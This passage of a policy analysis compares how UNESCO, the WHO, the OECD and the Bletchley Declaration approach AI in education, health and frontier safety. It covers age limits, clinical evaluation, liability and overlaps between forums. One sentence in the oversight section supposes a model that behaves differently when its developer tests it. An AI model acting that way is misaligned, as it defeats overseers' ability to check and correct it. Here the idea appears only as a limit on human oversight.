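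China is much more enthusiastic about AI in education but sets a limit close to UNESCO's. A plan from five government departments calls for AI in every element, stage and setting of education, according to *教育数字化发展全球图景* (2026), by the joint secretariat of the World Digital Education Alliance. Yet in 2025 China's education ministry issued guidelines telling primary schools not to let pupils use open-ended content generation on their own. Like UNESCO's limit, this one applies to independent use. The secretariat's article also lists the 2023 guidance among the UNESCO texts that countries can refer to, which is at least evidence that people close to Chinese policy have read it.

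*Dubai schools to receive new rules on AI use for children* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Dubai's education regulator is working on guidelines, due in 2027, about when children should begin using technology. The European Commission has revised its advice to teachers to cover generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. Like UNESCO's guidance, that advice is non-binding, but it explains the AI Act, which binds schools and suppliers in some cases.

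### How many institutions have rules

UNESCO's later surveys suggest that universities have made progress since 2023. Nearly two-thirds of higher education institutions that host a UNESCO Chair or belong to UNESCO's university network have guidance on AI or are developing it, according to EdCentral's *UNESCO survey*. Far fewer have a formal policy: 19% in a 2025 UNESCO survey, according to Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*. Both figures may come from the same survey, since the first includes institutions that are still writing their guidance.

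The first survey included schools, which were less likely than universities to have guidance, while the second covered only higher education, so the results do not show that the share with rules rose from under 10% to 19% in two years. Institutions with ties to UNESCO may also pay more attention to such rules than others. Institutions that have a policy did not necessarily take it from UNESCO or include the checks UNESCO recommended.

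Students have adopted generative AI much faster. By 2025/26, 95% of British undergraduates and around 90% of German students were using it. The OECD found that many rely on personal accounts with free consumer tools because their institutions do not provide anything better. The guidance recommends that universities check their official tools carefully, but those checks do not cover the other tools students use.

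The clearest figures on what education ministries have done predate UNESCO's guidance. UNESCO found that in 2022 only seven countries had AI frameworks or training programmes for teachers, and only 15 had included AI in their national curricula. Governments have done more since then. OECD's *Policies supporting responsible and systematic GenAI adoption in higher education* describes governments and national bodies increasingly offering guidance on responsible use and common approaches to buying AI tools. But nobody has published a count of how many governments have taken UNESCO's seven steps.

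### From the Beijing Consensus to competency frameworks

The 2023 guidance had two main predecessors. The first was the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education of May 2019. More than 50 ministers adopted it at a conference in Beijing, together with representatives of over 100 member states, UN agencies, universities and companies. It called for AI in education to serve people and for human contact between teachers and learners to remain central. Because many governments supported it, the Consensus has more political backing than the 2023 guidance, but it is less specific, and the General Conference did not adopt it as a Recommendation. The second was UNESCO's 2021 guidance for policy-makers on AI and education, which came before chatbots had become the main concern.

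In 2024 UNESCO published two frameworks setting out what students and teachers should learn about AI. *AI Competency Framework for Students* (Miao and Shiohira, 2024) describes 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and system design. Pupils progress from understanding to applying to creating. The framework for teachers has 15 competencies in five areas, including how to teach with AI. Education ministries can use these frameworks much more easily than the seven steps, because they are already responsible for writing curricula and training teachers.

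UNESCO's library record lists the student framework for early childhood, primary and secondary education. This is consistent with a minimum age of 13 for independent use, since a teacher can explain to eight-year-olds how a machine learns to recognise cats without giving them chatbot accounts. Ministries that don't distinguish learning about AI from using it may think the two UNESCO texts contradict each other.

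Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, is warier. It has complained of a "dizzying number" of indexes, frameworks and indicators on AI readiness, literacy and competence. Its *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026) makes the accusation in its title. This applies to UNESCO too, which has produced both readiness assessments and competency frameworks. The criticism has some merit, because a framework that describes the competent AI user makes it harder for a school to decide against using the technology in a particular subject. But pupils use chatbots whether or not their school has chosen them, and a school that teaches nothing about AI leaves them to learn from AI companies.

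### What ministers agreed in 2026

UNESCO's more recent publications focus more on what AI may take away from education. *AI and the Future of Education*, an anthology of 21 essays, explores dilemmas such as what to do about outdated forms of assessment. A separate report warned that AI could erode human rights and threaten students' access to good education, according to GovTech's *Sans Safeguards, AI in Education Risks Deepening Inequality*. In an essay for The UNESCO Courier's *Learning to think in the AI era* (2026), Holmes asks whether people still need to think.

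UNESCO has also begun to treat digital tools as public services that somebody has to buy and maintain. In March 2026 it launched a charter for public digital learning platforms with UNICEF and another UN agency. UNICEF published Giannini's description of such platforms as "core education infrastructure". In September UNESCO opened a consultation on subjects including age-appropriate AI, learner safety, procurement and the full cost of owning AI systems. Downes (2026), in *Global consultation on education in the age of AI*, noted how little time people had to comment, as replies were due by 15 October, four weeks after he wrote.

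That same month, some governments finally endorsed a text of this kind. On 8 September, ministers at a UNESCO meeting in Paris adopted a statement on protecting education as a common good. Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, counts 25 countries, including Brazil, Britain and Egypt. *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (穆, 2026), an article in a Chinese education newspaper, counts 23, citing UNESCO's website. Either figure is about an eighth of UNESCO's members.

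The statement is only a declaration, but its eight priorities are in some ways more practical than the seven steps of 2023. Ministers want AI systems in education to be auditable, and schools to be able to move their data elsewhere. Teachers should be trained before AI is deployed, and systems should be inclusive and work in several languages. Before adopting a system, governments should try to estimate its full cost, including hardware, exchange-rate risk and the cost of leaving it. Ministers also promised to improve their ability to evaluate and monitor the systems that schools use, and to switch them off if necessary.

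The priorities are less specific than the guidance about children's ages. They call for AI that suits the age and development of children and adolescents, but set no minimum age. Ministers may have thought a single number unwise, or may have been unable to agree on one.

Most of these priorities depend on education ministries' existing power to choose what they buy. A ministry usually can't regulate a chatbot company, but it can refuse to buy a product that nobody can audit or that prevents a school from moving its data elsewhere. If the contract requires the supplier to allow audits and data transfers, the supplier is legally bound to do so, whatever the status of the UNESCO text behind those requirements. Such contracts don't cover the free chatbots pupils use on their own phones, which only rules that apply directly to the companies can address. The Council of Europe (2024) has prepared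 a study for a legal instrument on AI in education, and that instrument could go further than guidance if governments adopt it.

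## The WHO's guidance on AI in health

Education ministries have little power over the companies that make chatbots. Health ministries have more, because nearly every country has some law on which medicines and medical devices companies may sell. The WHO's three main documents on AI therefore rely heavily on regulators. The documents set out ethical principles (2021), the evidence a regulator could request (2023) and detailed advice on generative AI (2024).

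### The six principles of 2021

The WHO published *Ethics and governance of AI for health* in June 2021, after 20 experts in fields such as medicine, law and technology had deliberated for 18 months. They wrote mainly for health ministries, at a time when most countries had no laws on AI in health care. A joint group of the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, reissued the text as the ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The experts agreed on six principles.

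| Principle | What should happen | A system that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protect autonomy | People stay in control of medical decisions, and patients give informed consent | Software that cancels an operation without a doctor's approval |
| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Designers show that a system is safe and accurate for a defined use | A tool that causes harm an ordinary blood test would have avoided |
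| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Enough information is public, before anyone uses the system, for people to debate it | A tool for ranking emergency patients whose workings the hospital keeps secret |
| Foster responsibility and accountability | Trained people use the system, and anyone it harms can obtain redress | One whose maker and hospital each refer complaints to the other |
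| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | The system works for people of every age, sex, income and ethnicity | A skin cancer detector that works badly on dark skin |
| Promote responsive and sustainable AI | Users keep assessing the system, designers limit its energy use, and employers retrain staff | A program that nobody checks after installing it |

The third principle can conflict with good medicine. Doctors sometimes use a treatment that trials have shown to work before anyone knows how it works. The experts applied the same reasoning to AI, and gave more weight to randomised trials than to an account of how the software reached its answer. They warned that an explanation can mislead, because the software finds associations, and a doctor who mistakes these for causes may use it for an untested purpose. They therefore wanted regulators to require randomised trials, though they admitted that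 trials are slow and expensive, and that an algorithm may change before the results are in.

### Evidence a regulator could request

The WHO published *Regulatory considerations on AI for health* in October 2023. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) counts 18 recommendations in it, under six topics: documentation, managing risk throughout a product's life, intended use and testing, data quality, privacy, and cooperation. A working group produced an earlier version, the ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022), with contributions from staff at American, European, British, Brazilian, Indian and Chinese regulators.

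Suppose a company trains software on German chest X-rays to detect tuberculosis and wants to sell it in Kenya. A Kenyan regulator following this document would ask the company to state the software's medical purpose and describe the patients in its training data. The company would then have to test the software on a separate set of X-rays from people like those in Kenyan clinics. After approving the software, the regulator would monitor it especially closely for a period.

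The 2023 document is more lenient about trials than the 2021 guidance. Its working group thought randomised trials could be appropriate for the riskiest tools, and that a comparison during ordinary clinical use might be enough for others. This approach is more realistic for a small regulator, though someone still has to decide which tools are risky.

The WHO has described the document's status inconsistently. On its web page, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, the WHO describes the document as "not intended as guidance, as a regulatory framework or policy". But its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called it "new guidance" in the press release, reproduced by the World Federation of Neurology (2023). In practice it is guidance, like the other two documents.

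### Five uses of large multi-modal models

In 2021 the WHO's experts did not foresee how soon generative AI would reach patients. According to Baker McKenzie (2024), the WHO issued separate guidance on large multi-modal models (LMMs) on 18 January 2024. The WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers five uses of LMMs.

| Use | Possible benefits | Main risks |
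|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and clinical care | A second opinion on difficult cases; draft replies to patients | False or biased answers; doctors who trust the machine too much or lose their skills; patients who cannot refuse its use |
| Use by patients | Explanations of an illness; help finding a clinical trial | False answers; manipulation; loss of privacy; less contact with doctors |
| Clerical work | Notes, translation, health records | Errors; different results from slightly different prompts |
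| Medical and nursing education | Texts suited to each student; practice with simulated patients | False information; students who defer to the machine; a new burden of learning digital skills |
| Research and drug development | Data analysis, editing, design of new compounds | Invented references; bias towards rich countries; nobody accountable for the text |

The WHO calls one risk to patients "epistemic injustice". A model can recognise only what its training has prepared it for. If a disabled patient describes pain in an unfamiliar way, the model may disregard her account, and she may not get the care she needs.

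The evidence available to the WHO was mixed. In an American study of 195 questions from an online forum, independent evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to those of doctors in nearly 80% of cases. In another study, language models invented material between 3% and 27% of the time, even when summarising a simple set of facts. Both studies tested models available in 2023, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones. But better accuracy does not remove the risk of excessive trust, because a doctor who has seen 500 correct answers in a row will probably check the next one less carefully.

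AI's safest early benefits may be in clerical work. Documentation took between a quarter and half of doctors' time in one study, and one doctor reported that an AI note-taker saved him up to two hours a day. The WHO wants a person to check the output, but expects this to take less effort than writing everything by hand.

The WHO also considered risks to whole health systems. A hospital might come to depend on a company's model, let its staff lose the skills the model replaced, and then find that the company updates it only for rich countries. Poor patients might get a chatbot while wealthier ones see a doctor. Governments will be tempted to accept this because the WHO expects a shortage of 10 million health workers by 2030, mainly in poorer countries.

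### Who should do what

The recommendations cover three stages of an AI product. A *developer* trains a general model, a *provider* turns it into a health product, and a *deployer* puts the product into use. Health officials normally use "provider" for hospitals and doctors, but in the WHO's scheme a hospital that offers patients a chatbot is a deployer.

According to the WHO's press release, quoted in Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, the guidance offers "over 40 recommendations for consideration". The full text has 41, divided below by main addressee.

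| Stage or subject | Developers | Governments and public bodies | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Provision | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Deployment | 0 | 7, two of them shared with others, such as universities | 3 |
| Liability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| International rules | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The WHO wants developers to disclose their training data, involve patients and health workers in design, and pay a living wage to the people who label data. It says deployers should not use a model where its biases make it unsuitable. They should also give prominent warnings and offer the product at a fair price and in languages their patients speak.

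Of the WHO's 41 recommendations, 28 are mainly for governments and public bodies. This emphasis makes sense because developers can ignore all ten of the recommendations addressed to them unless a government turns them into law. But the WHO's experts did not settle whether regulators should assess every general-purpose model or only the largest, which is one of the hardest questions for legislators. They feared that strict rules for all models would entrench the biggest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

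### What a country would have to enact

Four of the recommendations would require substantial legislation in many countries.

| Recommendation | What the law would have to do | What the WHO left open |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assesses and approves LMMs for health | Let an agency demand evidence and keep products off the market, and pay for expert staff | How much to spend: the duty applies "as resources permit" |
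| Outsiders audit LMMs after large-scale release and assess their impact | Make companies admit auditors, require published results by type of user, and punish refusal | What counts as large-scale, and who pays |
| Nobody experiments with unapproved clinical tools outside an authorised trial | Extend the rules on clinical trials to software | When a doctor's everyday use becomes an experiment |
| Victims can claim compensation whoever was at fault | Change the law on civil liability or create a fund | Which of several systems to choose |

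A country with a working medical device regulator could carry out the first recommendation by amending its existing law. The WHO wants the company to prove that its product is safe and effective, rather than the regulator to prove that it is dangerous.

The second is more unusual. A model's answers can change over time, and people use it in ways its maker never expected, so approval before release is not enough. Published results should show separately how the system affects people of different ages and races, and those with disabilities, because a tool that is right 95% of the time overall could still be wrong for half of a group that makes up 5% of its users. The law would also need standards for auditors, since the WHO warns that audits and assessments can be of poor quality.

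The WHO discusses three approaches to liability. The first is a *presumption of causality*, which it took from a proposed EU directive that the European Commission has since withdrawn. If a patient shows that a company broke a relevant duty and that the AI's performance probably contributed to the harm, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. The second is *strict liability*, under which companies pay for harm even if they were careful. The third is a *no-fault fund*, like those that compensate people injured by vaccines.

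Under a presumption, the patient must still find a breach, which is difficult if the company keeps its records secret. Strict liability removes that obstacle but may discourage hospitals from using tools that would do more good than harm. A fund may pay patients fastest, but it gives companies little reason to be careful unless they finance it and those whose products cause more injuries pay more. None of the three helps a patient who never learns that AI played a part in her treatment, so each would need to include a duty to tell patients when AI is used.

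### A patient chatbot through the three stages

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot on its website that tells patients whether their symptoms need a doctor.

**Development** begins when a technology company trains a general model. The WHO advises the company to first assess the risks to the people whose data it uses, to tell later users what the training data contain, and to employ testers who try to provoke dangerous answers. If the company does not want the model used for medicine, it can refuse to license it for that purpose, block medical questions or attach clear warnings.

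**Provision** starts when a smaller firm adapts the model into a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. The chatbot now has a medical purpose, so it probably counts as a medical device under European and American rules. When the WHO was writing, probably no such chatbot could meet the expected standards. The firm has to prove that its chatbot works as advertised, ideally in a randomised trial, and have an independent body audit its impact assessment. The government should also protect what patients type under data protection law. It could use consumer law to stop the chatbot from using phrases such as "I think", which may lead patients to treat it as a person.

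**Deployment** is the hospital's responsibility. The hospital learns from the two companies' disclosures that they tested the chatbot only on adults, so it excludes children. It also displays a prominent warning to patients and trains its staff to deal with people who arrive with the chatbot's advice. Independent auditors later find that the chatbot performs worse for older women, and the hospital suspends it.

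Before the audit, however, the chatbot told a 70-year-old woman with pain in her jaw to rest, and she had a heart attack. If the firm had skipped a test on older women that the law required, a presumption of causality would help her, but she would still need evidence that the advice probably delayed her treatment. If the firm had met every requirement, only strict liability or a fund would be likely to compensate her.

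The WHO's scheme protects a patient much less if she consults a general-purpose chatbot at home, because no firm has adapted the chatbot for medicine and no hospital has chosen it. The developer may also avoid medical device rules by making no medical claims. The WHO warns that in the United States she might be unable to recover damages. It recognises this "grey zone" between medical and "wellness" products, and wants governments to identify such applications, set common standards for them and keep any that fall short of those standards from the public.

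### The stronger powers the WHO has not used

The WHO can make rules that are much stronger than guidance. Its *Constitution*, in force since 1948, gives the World Health Assembly three kinds of power. *Papers Past*, a New Zealand online archive, reproduces the article on conventions (Papers Past).

| Instrument | How it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convention or agreement (Article 19) | The Assembly adopts it by a two-thirds vote, and it binds each member that accepts it | The tobacco control convention of 2003 |
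| Regulations (Articles 21 and 22) | They bind every member that does not reject them in time, but can cover only five subjects | The International Health Regulations, on the spread of disease |
| Recommendation (Article 23) | The Assembly adopts it, and members have no duty to follow its content | The 1981 code on marketing breast-milk substitutes |

The AI documents are none of these, because the Assembly did not adopt them. The 2024 guidance includes a notice that readers are responsible for how they interpret and use it.

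The WHO's own experts wrote in 2024 that governments should work together to set "appropriate, enforceable standards". Otherwise, companies hurrying to be first and governments competing for technological supremacy may neglect safety. Common rules would particularly help small countries, which can't make a large foreign company change its product. Regulations under Article 21 would also bind governments that did nothing, including those whose parliaments had never dealt with AI in health.

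One argument against a convention is that it takes longer than guidance. Negotiations usually take years, and after the Assembly adopts a convention, members have 18 months to take action on whether to accept it. The WHO published its LMM guidance 14 months after ChatGPT appeared. A treaty written at the same time might have contained detailed rules for models that companies had already replaced.

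Regulations would also have trouble covering all uses of AI in health. One of the five permitted subjects is standards for diagnostic procedures, which could plausibly include software that reads X-rays. Another is the safety of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products", which does not obviously include chatbots. Software that writes a doctor's notes probably falls outside all five. A country with no capable regulator might also be in breach as soon as the regulations took effect. Any binding rules would have less effect without the United States, which has many of the leading developers and considers itself no longer a member of the WHO.

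A convention on AI in health therefore looks premature, but a recommendation under Article 23 does not. Governments would have to accept its text, which they have never done with the WHO's guidance. The constitution also requires members to report every year on what they have done about the Assembly's recommendations, so even a non-binding text would add a reporting duty, as UNESCO's Recommendation does.

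Model legislation, which a parliament could copy and adapt, would be easier still. The 2021 experts suggested that the WHO consider writing some. The WHO's overview page, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, lists guidance, technical briefs and online courses, but no model law.

### What governments have done

The WHO's European office surveyed the 53 countries in its region in 2024 and 2025, and 50 answered. Only four had a national strategy specifically for AI in health, and seven more were developing one, according to UN News (2025). Yet 64% of respondents already used AI to assist diagnosis, and half used chatbots to support patients, according to ICT&health's *Only 8% of WHO Europe states have health AI strategies* (2025).

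These results come from a region that is rich by world standards, though it includes Central Asia, as Ahram Online's *Stronger safeguards needed as AI healthcare grows in Europe* (2025) notes. They also rely on governments' own reports about themselves. The low figure for strategies may overstate the neglect, because a country can regulate medical AI through general laws or cover hospitals in a wider AI strategy.

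In April 2026 WHO/Europe released a second report, *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026), on the 27 EU members. Nearly three-quarters of them used AI-assisted diagnostics and 63% used patient chatbots, according to EP PerMed's *WHO Report on AI in Health Care across EU Member States*. These figures are higher than those in the first report, but they do not show growth between 2025 and 2026 because both reports draw on the same survey. The survey data are from June 2024 to March 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *WHO says AI use in health care gaining ground across EU* (2026).

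The two reports suggest a gap between EU members and the rest of the region. If all 27 EU members were among the 50 countries that answered, about 17 had patient chatbots, compared with about eight of the other 23. Use has probably spread in both groups since March 2025.

The EU report also found that 81% of members involved stakeholders in governing health AI, according to NDTV. It urged governments to train health workers, consult patients and the public, and set up centres of excellence. Governments can do most of this without passing a law, so these priorities are much easier to meet than the audits and liability rules in the 2024 guidance. A government could report progress on all of them without improving an injured patient's claim to compensation.

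It is hard to find a regulator that has based a rule on the WHO's guidance. A US government website on patient safety lists the 2021 text as a resource (AHRQ PSNet's *Ethics & Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*). Law for ASEAN, a Thai government legal site, summarises the LMM guidance, and the OECD includes it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*). These listings show that officials have noticed the guidance, but they do not require anyone to follow it. Similar wording in a regulator's rules would also be weak evidence of the WHO's influence, because regulators' staff helped write the 2023 document.

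The WHO has since addressed narrower subjects, with a brief on AI in traditional medicine in 2025 and a discussion paper in 2026 on using AI to inform health policy. Under the paper's approach, officials may use AI to search large amounts of evidence, but people should still frame the questions, judge the evidence and weigh the ethics. Tanja Kuchenmüller of the WHO said that AI "should strengthen human deliberation, not replace it", according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*. The WHO offers the paper as a basis for further discussion with member states, so it is even more tentative than the guidance.

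### Countries without a capable regulator

The most demanding recommendations require regulatory expertise that many countries lack. To approve a medical chatbot, an agency needs people who can judge its training data, design a suitable trial and notice when a company's figures are misleading. The WHO concedes that regulators in low- and middle-income countries are already "under-resourced and overwhelmed" by their work on medicines. By adding the qualifier "as resources permit", the WHO avoids asking for the impossible, but it also excuses the countries whose patients have the least protection.

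These countries could rely on approvals by richer countries' regulators or share the work of registering products, as the 2021 guidance suggests. This avoids much duplicated effort. But it can fail, according to the ITU text, because an AI system may recommend a treatment that a poor country's hospitals cannot provide, and a regulator in a rich country may never ask how the system performs elsewhere. A sensible compromise would be to accept the foreign assessment of the software's general quality and require a smaller test on local patients.

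The WHO also proposes setting conditions through procurement. A health ministry that buys a chatbot for its hospitals can require disclosure of the training data, a risk assessment and an outside audit. The WHO says these conditions could be critical in countries that have neither a relevant law nor a regulator able to enforce one. But the ministry still needs someone who can understand the audit, and a small country may have little bargaining power with a large supplier. Neighbouring countries could reduce both problems by buying together.

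As in education, procurement contracts do not cover the free chatbots people use on their own phones. People with no doctor nearby may be the most likely to follow a chatbot's medical advice without checking it, and many of them live in countries whose regulators are least able to act.

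## Where the texts overlap and where they leave gaps

Governments and experts wrote these texts separately, in four settings between 2019 and 2024, often on the same subjects and with little reference to one another. A ministry that wants to follow all of them has to work out for itself where they agree.

### How the texts refer to one another

The Bletchley Declaration does not name the OECD, UNESCO or the WHO. It refers five times to existing fora "and other relevant initiatives", and mentions the UN once, in the name of the Sustainable Development Goals. Its reference to "common principles and codes of conduct" probably alludes to the OECD's principles and the G7's Hiroshima code. It names health and education as public services that AI could improve, but does not mention the guidance that already existed for either.

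The vague wording may have made agreement easier. China and India belong to UNESCO and the WHO but not to the OECD, so they had little reason to endorse the OECD by name. But the wording also leaves it unclear which forum should handle which risk.

The Chair's Summary, which the UK government wrote alone, is more specific than the Declaration. It records that several countries welcomed the coming review of the OECD Recommendation, and it says UNESCO's Recommendation has "the broadest current international applicability". The UK government also hoped that the scientific report commissioned at the summit would complement the work of the OECD and the UN's advisory body on AI. These remarks are friendly but do not assign a task to the OECD or UNESCO.

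The WHO seems to have had no role. It is not among the backers of the testing statement that the UK government published, and the Chair's Summary does not appear to mention it, although it does mention the ITU, the Council of Europe and several technical standards bodies. This is a little odd, because the governments were "especially concerned" about biotechnology and the WHO is the UN agency that deals with outbreaks of disease. The most likely explanation is that the governments saw biological risk as a security problem and the WHO's work on AI as a matter for hospitals.

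The OECD Recommendation also refers only in general terms to important work on AI in "other international governmental and non-governmental fora". The OECD names UNESCO, the EU and the Council of Europe only in the background pages, which governments did not adopt.

Organisations borrow from one another more than their texts suggest, though. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in their rules or guidance. Shared definitions probably do more to make the texts compatible than references to one another would.

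### The same words, different demands

Transparency, human oversight and responsibility appear in nearly every text on AI, which makes the texts look more alike than they are.

| Text | Transparency | Human oversight | Responsibility for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "context-appropriate transparency" about plans to reduce dangers | "appropriate human oversight", one item in a list of issues | Frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
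| OECD Recommendation | "meaningful information", including enough to challenge an output | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | AI actors are "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" |
| UNESCO Recommendation | People can learn the reasons for decisions that affect their rights | "final human determination" on life and death | Always lies with a person or organisation, never with the AI |
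| UNESCO guidance on generative AI | Providers explain how their models work and label what they generate | Parents supervise children's independent use | Providers give people a way to complain |
| WHO guidance | "transparency, explainability and intelligibility", before anyone uses the system | People stay in control of medical decisions | Anyone harmed can obtain redress |

Suppose a hospital uses software built on a frontier model to decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor, and a woman with a serious infection waits six hours.

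The developer of the model could meet the Bletchley version of **transparency** by publishing how it tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon. That would not tell the patient why she waited. Under the OECD's principle, she should know that AI was involved and receive enough information to challenge her place in the queue. Under UNESCO's, she could also put her case to a named member of staff with the power to correct her place. The WHO wants information published before the hospital starts using the software, so that people can debate whether to use it at all. A company could therefore give government testers detailed information and patients none, or the reverse.

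The texts call for different degrees of **human oversight**. The OECD asks that people be able to intervene, so a hospital complies if a nurse can overrule its software, even if she does so only once a year. UNESCO and the WHO want a person to make the important decisions. This costs the hospital much more because it takes up staff time, which the software was meant to save.

Neither kind of oversight would do much about the loss of control that worried governments at Bletchley. A nurse who checks every ranking can catch a bad one, but she can't tell whether the model behaves differently when its developer is testing it. A government that has solved the problem of overseeing decisions may wrongly believe it has also dealt with the problem of controlling the model.

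**Responsibility** in the Bletchley Declaration is mostly about preventing harm, and the text contains nothing on compensating victims. The OECD framework makes the hospital and its suppliers accountable for how the system works, each according to its role. The UNESCO framework rules out holding the AI system itself responsible. Only the WHO guidance discusses in detail how an injured patient could be compensated, including without proof of fault. If the woman wants compensation, the WHO guidance is the most useful of the five texts to her lawmakers, although it has less political backing than the three that governments accepted.

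Other AI guidelines have the same problem. Natorski cites a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines by Jobin and colleagues, who identified five core principles, including transparency and responsibility, and found substantive differences in how organisations interpreted and applied them. Agreeing on a word still helps, because it gives negotiators somewhere to start. But if a minister says that her country's transparency policy follows "international principles", it is still unclear what a company must disclose, or to whom.

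### What only one text covers

Some important subjects appear in only one of the texts.

- **Dangerous capabilities** are almost entirely a matter for the Declaration. The OECD's provision on overriding harmful systems, added in 2024, comes closest among the others, but it does not deal with what a model could do in the hands of an attacker.
- **A minimum age** for using chatbots alone appears only in UNESCO's 2023 guidance. UNICEF has separate guidance on AI for children, based on principles such as protection and empowerment.
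- **Clinical evaluation** belongs to the WHO. The OECD also works on AI in health, but its policy checklist is meant to help governments write strategies for expanding its use.
- **Social scoring and mass surveillance** are subjects on which only UNESCO's members took a clear position.

This specialisation is sensible up to a point. Education officials do not need advice on biological weapons, and experts on clinical trials are not the right people to set an age limit for chatbots. But it works badly for products that fall under several subject areas at once, such as general-purpose chatbots.

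A 14-year-old at home might ask a leading chatbot whether she can stop taking her antidepressants. Every text has some bearing on her case, but none gives a particular body the job of protecting her. The chatbot may well run on a frontier model, but the governments at Bletchley did not plan to work on harms like bad advice to one girl. The OECD's principle that AI should be safe in foreseeable use applies, without specifying who should test for this. She is over UNESCO's minimum age, and no teacher is present. The chatbot may escape the rules on medical devices because its maker advertises no medical purpose. The WHO guidance comes closest to helping her, since it calls for governments to set standards for products in this "grey zone", but governments would still have to write them.

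None of the texts clearly covers military AI. The Chair's Summary notes it as a further risk and welcomes a separate summit on the subject, which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in February 2023. UNESCO's passage on life-and-death decisions comes closest, but it may not cover weapons. The omission was probably necessary to get so many governments to agree on anything. It also means that a state could follow every text and still use AI in war in any way that existing law on war allows.

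### Which governments accepted which text

By the end of 2023, 19 of the 28 countries at Bletchley had adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Sixteen of them are OECD members, and the OECD (2024) report to ministers lists the other three, Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine, as non-member adherents. Saudi Arabia became the twentieth in June 2025. Counting New Zealand, an OECD member that joined the Declaration after the original 28, the figure is 21 out of 29.

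Eight of the Bletchley countries are not known to have adhered: China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Gazette's count includes an unnamed tenth adherent, which may be one of these eight that adhered without much publicity but is more likely to be the EU.

Twenty-two of the OECD's 38 members, including Mexico, Norway, Poland and Sweden, sent no delegation of their own to Bletchley, although the EU represented 16 of the 22.

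All 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 belonged to the WHO at the time, and all but Israel, which left in 2018, belonged to UNESCO. Five of these countries show how much the combinations of memberships can differ.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Agreed | Not an adherent | Member, and part of the 2021 consensus | Member |
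| India | Agreed | Not an adherent, but in the Global Partnership on AI | Member, and part of the 2021 consensus | Member |
| Kenya | Agreed | Not an adherent | Member, and part of the 2021 consensus | Member |
| Nigeria | Agreed | Not an adherent | Member, and part of the 2021 consensus | Member |
| United States | Agreed | Adherent and OECD member | Member until 31 December 2026, but not in 2021 | Considers that it left on 22 January 2026; the WHO disagrees |

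India is unusual in taking part in work based on the OECD's principles without having formally accepted them. It does so through the Global Partnership, of which it was a founding member in 2020, according to the OECD.

The table also shows that, of the three texts governments formally accepted, the Bletchley Declaration is the only one that both China and the United States accepted. This is a real distinction for a vague text with no organisation behind it, and it supports Sunak's decision to invite China. However, both countries have also accepted other broad statements, such as the G20's AI principles and the New Delhi Declaration.

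Roughly 140 of UNESCO's 194 members neither joined the Bletchley Declaration nor adhere to the OECD Recommendation. UNESCO's Recommendation is the only one of the three that their governments have accepted, though they may have endorsed other texts at later summits.

### What the American withdrawals change

The United States is still a member of UNESCO in early December 2026 but leaves on 31 December. The legal consequences for the AI Recommendation are small, because only the country's duty to report will end. Member states also had to submit the text to their national authorities, but the United States rejoined UNESCO only in 2023, after the deadline for doing so had passed, so there is a good argument that this duty never applied to it.

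The political loss is larger. For now, UNESCO can no longer hope to bring the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, into its system of reports and readiness assessments. American campaigners will also find it harder to use the Recommendation at home, since their government was absent when other states agreed it and will soon leave UNESCO again.

The dispute over whether the United States has left the WHO hardly matters for its existing AI guidance, because that guidance creates no duties for members. The dispute would matter if the World Health Assembly adopted a recommendation on AI, because members would then have to report on it.

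Staff from the American medical regulator contributed to the WHO's 2023 document on regulation, and without such people the WHO will find it harder to write good future guidance about American products. American regulators would also have less influence over the evidence that other countries demand from American companies.

The United States has not left the OECD and is still listed as a member of the Global Partnership. From January it will therefore take part in AI policy mainly through the OECD, the G7, the summits and its own agreements with companies, while China will work mainly through the UN and its agencies. Neither government's stated reasons for staying in or out of these organisations have much to do with the wording of their AI texts, but the result is fewer forums where both have to answer the same questions.

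### Useful division of labour or a choice of weak forums

People in this field disagree about whether so many parallel texts help. Defenders see a division of labour in which each body does what it knows best. Critics say governments can pick the forum with the least demanding commitments and cite it as proof that they are acting.

In its submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the OECD (2026) describes existing initiatives as playing "important and complementary roles" and urges the Dialogue to connect them and avoid duplication. The best evidence that they are complementary is that organisations use one another's work. According to the OECD, the UN's new scientific panel drew on several OECD resources for its preliminary report of July 2026, including the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and its database of national policies. The database now holds more than 2,200 initiatives,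 over twice as many as in January 2024, and it would be wasteful for the UN to build another.

The submission is also evidence of rivalry. Asked which initiatives the Dialogue should build on, the OECD described two that it plays a central part in running, the Global Partnership and the Hiroshima reporting framework. It did not mention UNESCO's Recommendation. Any organisation would promote its own work in such a document, but doing so allows overlap to persist even though everyone involved speaks against duplication.

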